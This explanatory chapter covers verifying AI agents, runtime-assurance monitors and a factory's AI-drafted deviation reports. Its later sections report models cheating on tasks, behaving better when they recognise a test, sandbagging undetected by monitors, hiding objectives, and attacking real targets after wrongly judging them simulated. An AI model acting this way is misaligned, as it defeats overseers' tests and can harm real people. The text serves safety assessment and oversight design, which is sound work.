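### Whether anyone can prove that an agent will behave

An *agent* acts repeatedly, and each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Jilk (2016) argues in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that no general procedure can verify such a system. He represents a standard of behaviour as a set of acceptable histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent did and observed. The standard must rule something out and always leave the agent at least one acceptable next action. An agent conforms if it never moves from an acceptable history to an unacceptable one.

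Jilk's theorem is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent conforms. It follows from Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. For example, an agent might behave well while running a long calculation in the background, then do something forbidden if the calculation ever finishes. Deciding whether this agent conforms means deciding whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

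The usual reply is that developers can use only designs whose conformance they can prove, so they don't need a procedure that works for every agent. Jilk accepts that the theorem allows this. For example, an agent that never does anything conforms trivially, and he thinks a separate component that blocks unacceptable actions could be fairly easy to verify.

The theorem does not apply to the vial classifier. A ReLU network performs a fixed number of steps and stops, so a verifier could in principle work through all its cases, and the only barrier is the amount of computation required. The same is true of a language model that reads a text of limited length and produces one token, although 10⁹⁴ inputs are far too many to check one by one. A language model that runs programs and keeps unlimited notes is much closer to the agent Jilk had in mind.

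Jilk objects to relying on restricted designs for two practical reasons. Developers would need a new proof after every change to the software, and the proof for an agent that learns would have to cover everything it might ever experience. Both objections are weaker for a static model with an automatic verifier, since the factory can run the verifier again after each retraining. Jilk also expects that an agent limited enough to be proved would no longer be general. That would hardly matter to a factory that only wants to inspect vials, though it would matter a great deal to a company selling a general-purpose assistant.

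His argument about validation is harder to answer. People care about the consequences of an agent's actions, and predicting those requires a model of the world, including the people in it. If the rule is "never kill a human", a list of forbidden methods will always be incomplete, and a rule against *causing* a death requires somebody to define "cause". Restricting the agent's design doesn't solve this unless its surroundings are also restricted, as they are on a production line.

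Jilk concludes that people should stop using words like "guarantee" about the safety of general AI. Regulators seldom demand a guarantee, since the AI Act and aviation rules both allow some chance of failure. A developer who offers a proof should state exactly which property it proves and for which range of inputs, and give the assessor separate evidence that the property is the right one.

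## Surrounding a model with checks that can be verified

Jilk's idea of a separate component that blocks unacceptable actions is an old one in safety engineering. A complicated component that engineers can't verify proposes each action, and a simpler one that they can verify determines whether it goes ahead. The simpler component, called a *runtime monitor*, checks inputs or outputs during use and can block them or switch to a safe fallback. The developer then needs strong evidence about the monitor and the fallback, but can manage with weaker evidence about the model.

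F-16 fighters carry a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverifiable component in this case, but the same design works when a neural network is flying the aircraft.

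### How the switching rule works

Control engineers call the basic design the *Simplex architecture*. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper and quotes a later summary of the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". The safe controller only has to keep the system safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it doesn't have to do the same job as the controller it replaces.

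Suppose a neural network is driving a car straight at a wall 40 metres away. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible, which slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. A car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, so braking can prevent a collision at any speed up to about 25 metres per second (91 km/h).

A monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule, while the violation can still be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. They define a *safe set*, which contains only states from which the system can still avoid every future violation.

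The monitor and the brakes also take time to act. If half a second passes between a sensor reading and the brakes taking hold, and the car keeps its speed until then, the condition for safety becomes

0.5*v* + *v*²/16 ≤ 40

This lowers the limit to 21.6 metres per second (78 km/h). Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the network's next command would keep the car in the safe set. If so, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, it applies the brakes.

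Engineers then have to prove three things:

- The car starts in the safe set.
- The monitor passes only commands that keep the car in the safe set.
- Braking from any state in the safe set keeps the car in it.

The car therefore never hits the wall, whatever the network commands. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so its developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the car. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the true limit is 16 metres per second (58 km/h). A monitor that used the dry-road figure would still allow 78 km/h, and the car would need 69 metres to stop. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the distance correctly and that the switch works.

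The safe set is hard to calculate for most real systems, so engineers often use a smaller region that they can prove is safe. As a result, the monitor intervenes earlier than it needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the fallback can recover. Engineers can instead simulate the fallback during operation and check that it would still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise, and that checking a predicted path at separate points doesn't strictly rule out a violation between them.

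The monitor also needs protection from the component it supervises. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural network and its monitor on the same chip but in isolated domains, so that a fault or cyberattack in the network's domain would not reach the monitor. The monitor could also take over if the network's output came too late. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover, the fallback controller contained unsafe behaviour by the network. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which this simple controller would recover. For the rover, they instead set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles, because equations that cover every danger it might meet are hard to write.

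The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out equipment and can make the system unstable. A *latched* monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person resetting the system.

### Aviation's standard for runtime assurance

Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*, and the standards body ASTM (2021) publishes a standard for it, F3269. Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the standard, explain how a developer would apply it.

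The developer first determines the assurance level the unverified function would need. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet that level, so a level A function needs a level A monitor. Meeting the level is still demanding, but DO-178C suits a small conventional program.

Next, the developer lists the conditions in which the function is supposed to operate. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or prohibit operation in those conditions. The operating domain may therefore be smaller than the one in which the model performs well.

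The monitor may use data from unverified sources only after other software has checked it, for instance by comparing one sensor with another. Without such a check, Boeing's MCAS intervened repeatedly in response to readings from one faulty sensor.

The fallback depends on the aircraft. In a German cargo-drone project, if the drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. Another example in the standard is a machine-learning autopilot that has a conventional fallback and that the pilot can also disengage.

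### Applying the design to the deviation drafter

To build a monitor for the deviation drafter, the factory can first limit what the model can do. The model fills in a form and has no access to the system that releases batches. The form has separate fields for the highest temperature, the duration, the affected batches, the classification, the probable cause and the procedures cited. Ordinary code checks each field before anyone sees the draft. If the draft fails, an employee writes the assessment from scratch, as employees did before the factory had a language model.

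| Requirement | Checked by | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every field is present and in the right format | Code | The content |
| The highest temperature matches the cold store's log | Code | The thermometer |
| The draft lists every batch that was in the cold store | Code, using warehouse records | A batch that someone moved without scanning it |
| "Minor" appears only if temperature and duration stayed within set limits | Code | The limits |
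| Each cited procedure is approved and current, and contains the quoted words | Code | Whether the passage supports the conclusion |
| The probable cause fits the evidence | A second model or a person | Anything the checker overlooks |
| A qualified person has signed the final version | Code, using training records | Whether that person read it |

The batch check removes the drafter's most dangerous error, provided the warehouse records are right. It also makes the model unnecessary for that field, because code that can find a missing batch can write the whole list. Developers should probably move as much work as they can from the model into code.

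An exact check limits the harm a wrong answer can do, but does not make the answer correct. A hospital's software can reject any dose of a drug outside 5 to 20 mg, but a patient who needs 5 mg could still receive 20 mg. Similarly, a citation can be genuine but irrelevant. In Pharmaceutical Online's interview, Köllisch recommends keeping records that link each answer to its source material, so that a reviewer can at least find and read the passage.

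No rule can establish whether a root-cause explanation is sound. For example, if a draft attributes the cold store's rise in temperature to a blocked filter, code can confirm that a technician found the filter blocked, but somebody still has to judge whether the blockage would have raised the temperature by six degrees overnight.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish these cases by what the monitor needs to perceive. A drone's monitor can find its position with a conventional navigation system, so engineers can verify the monitor completely. A self-driving car's monitor may have to recognise pedestrians, which takes another trained model. If that model overlooks a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified braking rule is useless. The deviation drafter's batch check resembles the drone's monitor because it reads a database. A check on the root cause has to read free text, so it can't be more reliable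 than whatever reads the text.

### Combined failure rates

Suppose the drafter is wrong in 2 per cent of drafts and the monitor misses 5 per cent of errors. In 10,000 drafts there would be 200 errors, and the monitor would miss 10 of them, so 0.1 per cent of drafts would be wrong and get through.

That calculation assumes that the monitor is as good at catching the drafter's errors as it was at catching the errors in its own test. In general,

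P(error gets through) = P(model is wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model is wrong)

If the monitor misses half of this drafter's errors, 100 wrong drafts, or 1 per cent, get through. This could easily happen if the monitor is another language model with the same blind spots.

Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000 and claim one in 100 million, because it is no easier to establish that failures are independent here than for separately written versions of a program. But they accept that evidence can support modest confidence in that independence.

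An exact check avoids this problem. If code compares the draft with a correct list of batches, it catches every omission, including those in records that any language model would be likely to misread. As long as the code and the warehouse records are right, the factory can claim a miss rate of zero for omissions without having to consider whether two failures are independent.

Testing a model-based monitor separately from the drafter saves little effort. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses at most 5 per cent of the drafter's errors, the factory would have to test it on 59 of those errors, and it would have to catch all 59. At one error in 50 drafts, people would have to check about 2,950 drafts to find them. The factory could instead test the drafter and the monitor together. If no wrong draft gets through in a random sample of 2,995, that supports the 0.1 per cent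 limit directly, without assuming anything about whether the monitor and the drafter fail independently.

Retrying after a rejection can undo some of the monitor's benefit. For example, the drafter might get an unusual incident record wrong nine times out of ten. If an employee takes over after one rejection, the chance of a wrong draft getting through is 4.5 per cent. If the software keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the chance rises to 31 per cent, because the monitor has many more opportunities to miss an error. A latched design, in which the first rejection sends the record to a person, is safer.

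### Measured performance and false alarms

A monitor's performance can vary greatly between hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests of automatic emergency braking, which is a monitor for human drivers. The systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A buyer would learn very little from an average over both. For the same reason, a factory should measure a guardrail separately for omitted batches, invented facts and unsound causes.

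A language model can also check its own work. In one experiment that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, researchers had a model extract materials, values and units from scientific papers, then repeatedly prompted it to criticise and improve its answers. About 90 per cent of the extracted data were correct. Current models would probably do better, but one error in ten after checking is far too many for a drug factory. A factory would need figures for its own model and task. EMA sought this kind of evidence on guardrails at its summer workshop.

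False alarms matter as much as missed errors, because people stop using a monitor that annoys them. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landings or refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

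To quantify this concern, the developers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic manoeuvre wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A wider margin would protect against more errors in the sensors and terrain data, but it would also cause more interventions that pilots considered unnecessary.

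Suppose the drafter's monitor catches 190 of the 200 errors and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 9,800 good drafts. It would reject 484 drafts, 294 of them good. Adding checks increases the number of good drafts rejected. If five checks each wrongly rejected 3 per cent of good drafts, independently of one another, 14 per cent of good drafts would fail at least one. Exact checks can also raise false alarms, for example when a batch number contains a harmless extra space.

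### People as the last check

An employee signs every draft that passes the factory's automatic checks. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that people are dependable in this role, because they tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. Psychologists call the tendency to trust it too much *automation bias*.

People can also hold on to a wrong explanation despite seeing evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the 1989 Kegworth air crash. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut that engine down. Several instruments correctly indicated a fault in the left engine, which then failed, and 47 people died. A reviewer who reads a fluent account of a blocked filter may similarly stop looking for other causes.

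A good monitor makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect. If one in 1,000 of the drafts that reach her contains an error and she signs 20 a week, she will see about one bad draft a year. She gets almost no practice at finding errors, and the factory can't tell from her ordinary work how many she would catch.

If a manufacturer relies on a human reviewer in place of full testing, draft Annex 22 would require it to monitor the reviewer's performance and state the reviewer's responsibility in the description of intended use. Bhandari, the compliance consultant, describes this in Pharmaceutical Online as a trade-off between testing the model and monitoring the person. He thinks monitoring is harder because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

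The factory could measure her performance by planting errors in some drafts, then removing those drafts before they affect a real batch. If she catches every one of 29 randomly chosen planted errors, the factory can claim with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind. The result will overstate her performance if she knows she is being tested, or if the planted errors are more obvious than the model's own. The factory might also ask her to write down a probable cause before she sees the draft, which takes longer but gives her an opinion of her own to compare with it.

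Reviewing drafts one at a time would still miss patterns such as the one in Bhandari's case, where the tool rated one site's deviations too low. Code could compare ratings across sites every month and flag unusual differences. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures like this, called *safety performance indicators*, as early warnings. For a self-driving car, an indicator might count how often the car comes within a metre of a pedestrian, even if it never hits one. Bhandari's client also now requires a formal change and an assessment to use the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

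### When there is no safe fallback

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that deals with control and protection systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), calls for alternative safety arguments where AI doesn't fit conventional standards. A verified monitor can supply part of such an argument. But the IET also warns that adding AI makes a system more complex, which can itself reduce safety, and a monitor adds more parts that can fail.

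Traditional safety engineering assumes that a responsible person can take over, that the system behaves deterministically, and that engineers know the conditions it will meet. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that none of these assumptions holds for AI systems that act increasingly on their own in open surroundings. Their example is emergency braking, which prevents some accidents but can cause serious harm if it happens at the wrong time.

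Stopping is often the simplest fallback, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. A holding pattern may be possible instead if the aircraft has enough fuel and clear airspace. A car can stop, but San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews. Most monitors for automated driving check for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether a command would leave the vehicle able to finish its journey, because a series of individually safe choices can leave it stranded.

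Nuclear plants use layered protection. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system takes over if it leaves that range. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the safety argument rests mainly on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. They suggest using AI-based monitors as a similar middle layer. For the deviation drafter, a second language model could catch many poor explanations before they reach the reviewer, but the factory shouldn't count on it when claiming a failure rate unless it has tested the two models together.

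If the monitor rejects a draft, an employee writes the assessment while the batch stays on hold. This fallback depends on the factory keeping enough people who can still do that work. If a supplier's update makes the monitor reject every draft, the factory will need those people at once, and after two years of signing the model's drafts they may be out of practice. A long hold can also harm patients if the drug is in short supply. The factory should test the fallback too, for instance by switching the drafter off for a week each year and checking how well and how quickly employees write assessments without it.

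## Models that may behave differently when tested

A reviewer who knows that the factory has planted errors will probably read more carefully than usual, and an AI system may also behave differently when tested. A factory may have 299 incident records without an omission, or a low miss rate for its guardrail, but these figures apply to daily use only if the system behaves the same way there.

Regulators have met this problem in conventional software. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because nobody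 writes the rules it applies.

The vial classifier cannot recognise a test. If it does better on test vials than on the production line, the cause is some difference in the pictures, such as the lighting from the bench lamp. A general-purpose language model may recognise a test, because its training text includes material on how people test AI, and a prompt can contain signs that somebody made the situation up.

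*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. If behaviour is invariant, awareness does little to weaken the evidence from tests. Anthropic asks for invariance in its document on how Claude models should behave. A model may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real.

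### What testers have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the government, often before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers want.

Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and much weaker than acting on it. The figure would also matter less if the model considered the same possibility just as often in ordinary use. But at that rate, only about 20 runs in 500 would show no suspicion, which leaves testers very little to compare against. Even if none of those 20 runs failed, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than about 14 per cent.

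In Anthropic's own measure, as cheema describes it, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

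This is closer to what an assessor needs than AISI's figure, because it concerns the model's choices. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The choice might be whether to make a harmless remark about the test or whether to cheat.

One small experiment estimates how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when one extra line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.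 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

An assessor who ran only the labelled version would have reported about a fifth of the cheating seen in the unlabelled one. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this task and this line because they seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. The 34 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary use, because the unlabelled task was still artificial. Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task whose scoring system was flawed, though the researcher had not set it as a trap.

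Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. Anthropic had already raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

A newer model may do better in tests because of better training, or because it more often recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

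A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

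Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated in a test may do the same in use.

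Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it suspected a test. Anthropic said that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

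A model may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, could do this without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't do something, though a good score still proves that it can.

### Why a clean record may prove little

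A *hidden objective* is an aim that influences what a model does but that the model does not reveal. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout the tests leaves the same record as a model without one, so an assessor cannot tell from the record which one she has.

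Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let *h* be the assessor's starting probability that the model has a hidden objective, and suppose a model without one always passes. After a clean record, her probability should be

*h* × *c* / (*h* × *c* + 1 − *h*)

where *c* is the chance that a model with a hidden objective would also produce a clean record. Suppose *h* is 10 per cent. If the objective would show in one test in 100, then 299 clean tests bring *c* down to about 5 per cent and her probability to about 0.5 per cent. If it would never show in a test, *c* is 1 and her probability stays at 10 per cent, however many tests she adds.

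Real models fall somewhere between these cases. AISI's exercise caught Mythos 5 in nine runs, so tests do expose some unwanted behaviour. But nobody can measure *c* for a model that hides well, because its successes go uncounted.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. The argument draws on more than the models' behaviour, with four claims about experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training actually used, and the alignment assessment. Each claim makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, and a model that recognised tests could undermine more than one of them. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may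 be more common than Anthropic believes.

### Whether the law demands proof of absence

The texts of the main laws require less than reviewable evidence of "the absence of hidden objectives", although Seth and Sankarapu write that governance frameworks require it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not require them to prove that a model lacks a particular aim.

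A provider can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies. Under the code, signatories should assess loss of control as one of the risks, examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and test in ways that minimise the risk of the model deceiving the testers. They do not have to rule deception out, which would be much harder.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of a model evading its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report, normally within 15 days, any case where a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic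 risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law does not require developers to prove that their models are free of such deception.

The demand for proof of absence is Seth and Sankarapu's inference. They reason that a report on catastrophic risk is meaningful only if the developer can establish that absence. They concede that a developer can comply with SB 53 even when an outsider has no way to check the underlying claim. The danger is that someone reads "we assessed the risk of loss of control as low" to mean that a test ruled it out.

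### The comparison of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks using a scale of access to a model. At the lowest level, an outsider can only query the model. At successive levels, they can also read the developer's documents, then inspect some of the model's internal activity, then examine everything, including the training data. A separate top level covers state bodies with legal powers.

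The colour ratings compare the access that each instrument's accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators such as AISI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Green means the evaluators' access is enough, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means closing it would take access or tools not yet in wide use. Of the 21 instruments, 16 are amber, three are red, Singapore's AI Verify is part green and part amber, and one has no colour.

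| Instrument | Access its evidence assumes | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Queries and documents | Amber |
| EU code of practice | Queries | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Queries and documents | Red |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 (high-risk systems) | Documents and some internal access | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Queries | Green and amber |

The colours don't follow the rule. Eight of the amber instruments, including the EU code, assume only that evaluators can query the model. Evaluators can do this, so the rule would make all eight green. Article 55 and SB 53 assume the same access but get different colours. The colours seem to reflect whether the two researchers think an instrument's aims go beyond its evidence, which is a reasonable question but a matter of judgement.

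They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they say it has no civil penalties. California's attorney general can in fact seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in court. Both researchers work for a company, Lexsi Labs, and rules that required evidence from inside models would create business for firms that can produce it. The identical-record argument doesn't depend on the comparison, so none of this affects it.

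### Evidence from inside the model

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers inside a running model. Researchers train it to tell apart examples such as honest and deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite a probe that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

Those figures come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, and they apply more narrowly than the summary suggests. The researchers studied one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in a few scenarios such as concealing insider trading. They set the 1 per cent false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, so honest answers about insider trading might well trigger false alarms more often. The researchers called probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

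The probe classifies whether the model's current response is a lie. It may find nothing if the model's hidden objective has no bearing on the question, so a clean reading is also weak evidence that no such objective exists.

Blind audits test whether investigators can discover a model's aims. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers used in training would reward, even where those scorers were known to be wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

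Seth and Sankarapu attribute the winning teams' success to interpretability tools. But those teams also had the training data, so the exercise can't show how much each contributed. It does support giving auditors more access than the ability to query a model. It can't show how often auditors would miss a hidden objective, because it involved only one model with one planted objective. An objective that arose by accident might also be harder to find than a planted one.

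### A proposed pilot

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add internal evidence to the voluntary tests they already run. The developer would first make a claim that someone can check on cases the evaluator holds, for instance that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making a biological weapon. Alongside the refusal rate, it would then supply three kinds of evidence:

- a linear probe that predicts from internal activity whether a prompt is of the relevant kind;
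- an *activation-patching* result, in which researchers replace activity in one part of the model to find out which parts the refusal depends on;
- a comparison showing that this internal structure appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The evaluator would repeat the analysis inside sealed hardware that keeps the model's parameters secret, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they call the full package aspirational for models above about 400 billion.

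The pilot excludes any claim that an evaluator can't settle with a test on held-back cases. Surprisingly, this rules out "this model has no hidden objective", the claim that the rest of the argument is about. The pilot could usefully show that a refusal has a stable internal basis, but that wouldn't establish that the model has no hidden objective.

The probe's minimum score, an AUROC of 0.95, is also modest. A probe with that score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 95 per cent of the time. If the scores for both kinds of case follow normal curves of equal width, it catches only half of the positive cases at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

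Seth and Sankarapu think another objection is the most serious, which is that evidence from inside a model might look like an explanation without being one, as the heat maps that mostly trace edges do. They answer that three kinds of evidence are less likely to all be wrong than one kind alone. They also say that if the pilot can't produce reproducible results, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

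Voluntary access is a fragile basis for this testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, but it worked from the company's report alone (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

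### Claims that behaviour can support

Most approvals don't depend on knowing a model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a model's bias is within limits, that it is robust against specified disturbances, and that it *has* a capability. Singapore's AI Verify gets its partial green rating because most of its claims are of this kind. Seth and Sankarapu would reconsider their position if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release.

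The factory's exact check on the deviation drafter's list of batches, for example, works whatever the model's aims are and whether or not the model suspects a test. Developers of more capable systems use the same reasoning when they design *AI control* measures, which limit the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned. An argument that relies on these controls needs evidence that they work, and that evidence would also be weaker if the model behaved well only while someone was testing them.

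For the parts of the draft that code can't check, an expert can grade a random sample of the factory's real drafts from last month, chosen after the model wrote them so that nothing in the records marks them as a test. If 3 of 300 drafts were unacceptable before approval and 15 of 300 are unacceptable in use, the factory should investigate. The records may have changed, or the model may have behaved differently under test. Running the original test records again in their everyday format would help distinguish these explanations.

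This works because a bad draft does limited harm before someone finds it. The factory can tolerate 15 bad drafts and learn from them because a reviewer checks the draft and the batch stays on hold before it can reach a patient. An agent that can release batches by itself, or change the software that checks them, may do serious damage the first time it behaves differently from its tests. Checking a sample of last month's work would reveal the problem too late to prevent that damage.

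## From evidence to approval, and approval after changes

Before the factory can use its vial classifier, someone has to decide whether the test results, the proofs and the monitors are enough together. No formula combines them. A miss rate, a proof about brightness and a log of line stoppages each inform a different part of the decision.

Engineers usually connect evidence to approval with an *assurance case*, the general form of the safety case that nuclear operators write. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is what the developer wants the assessor to accept, and the argument explains why the evidence would show that the claim is true. Developers often submit a large set of results without the argument, so the assessor has to guess why they thought the results were sufficient.

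### A short case for the vial classifier

Suppose the factory claims that, on filling line 2, version 3.2 of the classifier misses at most 1 per cent of vials with each listed type of defect. The argument has five steps, and the claim fails if any of them is wrong. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. A miss rate of 1 per cent is acceptable for each type | Measured miss rates of human inspectors; a process expert's signed assessment of the harm |
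| 2. The classifier met that limit in the test | 299 defective vials of each type, with no misses; labels confirmed by three experts |
| 3. The test vials resemble the defective vials the line will produce | Cracks, fibres and bad seals: natural examples, each from a different batch. Glass particles: 30 natural examples and 269 that a technician prepared |
| 4. The line stays within the operating domain or stops | Light meter, range checks and records of trial stoppages |
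| 5. The installed model is the one that passed | Matching checksums, which are short codes computed from the model's file that change if the file does |

For glass particles, the third step is the weakest. The 269 prepared vials count as evidence only if the classifier treats them like natural ones, and 30 natural examples without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10 per cent. The other evidence doesn't strengthen this step, however good it is.

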